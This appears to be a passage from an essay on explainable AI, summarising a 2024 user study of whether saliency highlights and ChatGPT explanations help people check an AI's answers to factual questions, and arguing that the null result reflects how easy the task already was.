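Saliency methods also work on text, highlighting the words that most influenced the output. If Fok and Weld are right, highlights should help people verify a model's answers to factual questions when the source is trusted, but not its output on film reviews. For example, a highlighted sentence that gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm is enough to verify the answer "Ulm".

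*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) used questions of this kind, each with a passage that contained the answer. By design, half of the AI's answers were right. Two groups of the 136 participants saw the answers without an explanation. The other groups saw them with different explanations, including highlights computed by integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, highlights made by people, and written explanations from ChatGPT.

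Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. People rated the human highlights as more helpful than the computed ones but did no better with them. The group with integrated gradients scored highest, although people rated those highlights lowest for helpfulness, quality and trust. The groups without explanations also scored higher than those with human highlights, relevance propagation or ChatGPT's explanations, but not significantly.

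Participants who trusted the AI less did better, which Pafla and colleagues interpret as a sign that good explanations of wrong answers can mislead people. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because distrust helps with any AI that is wrong half of the time, however it explains its answers.

The null result is a problem for the verification argument, because highlights should have made checking easy in this task. The most likely reason is that checking was already easy, since a participant can find Einstein's birthplace in a short passage without highlighting. Highlights may save more work in a long contract or a patient's full medical record, where finding the right place is most of the task.
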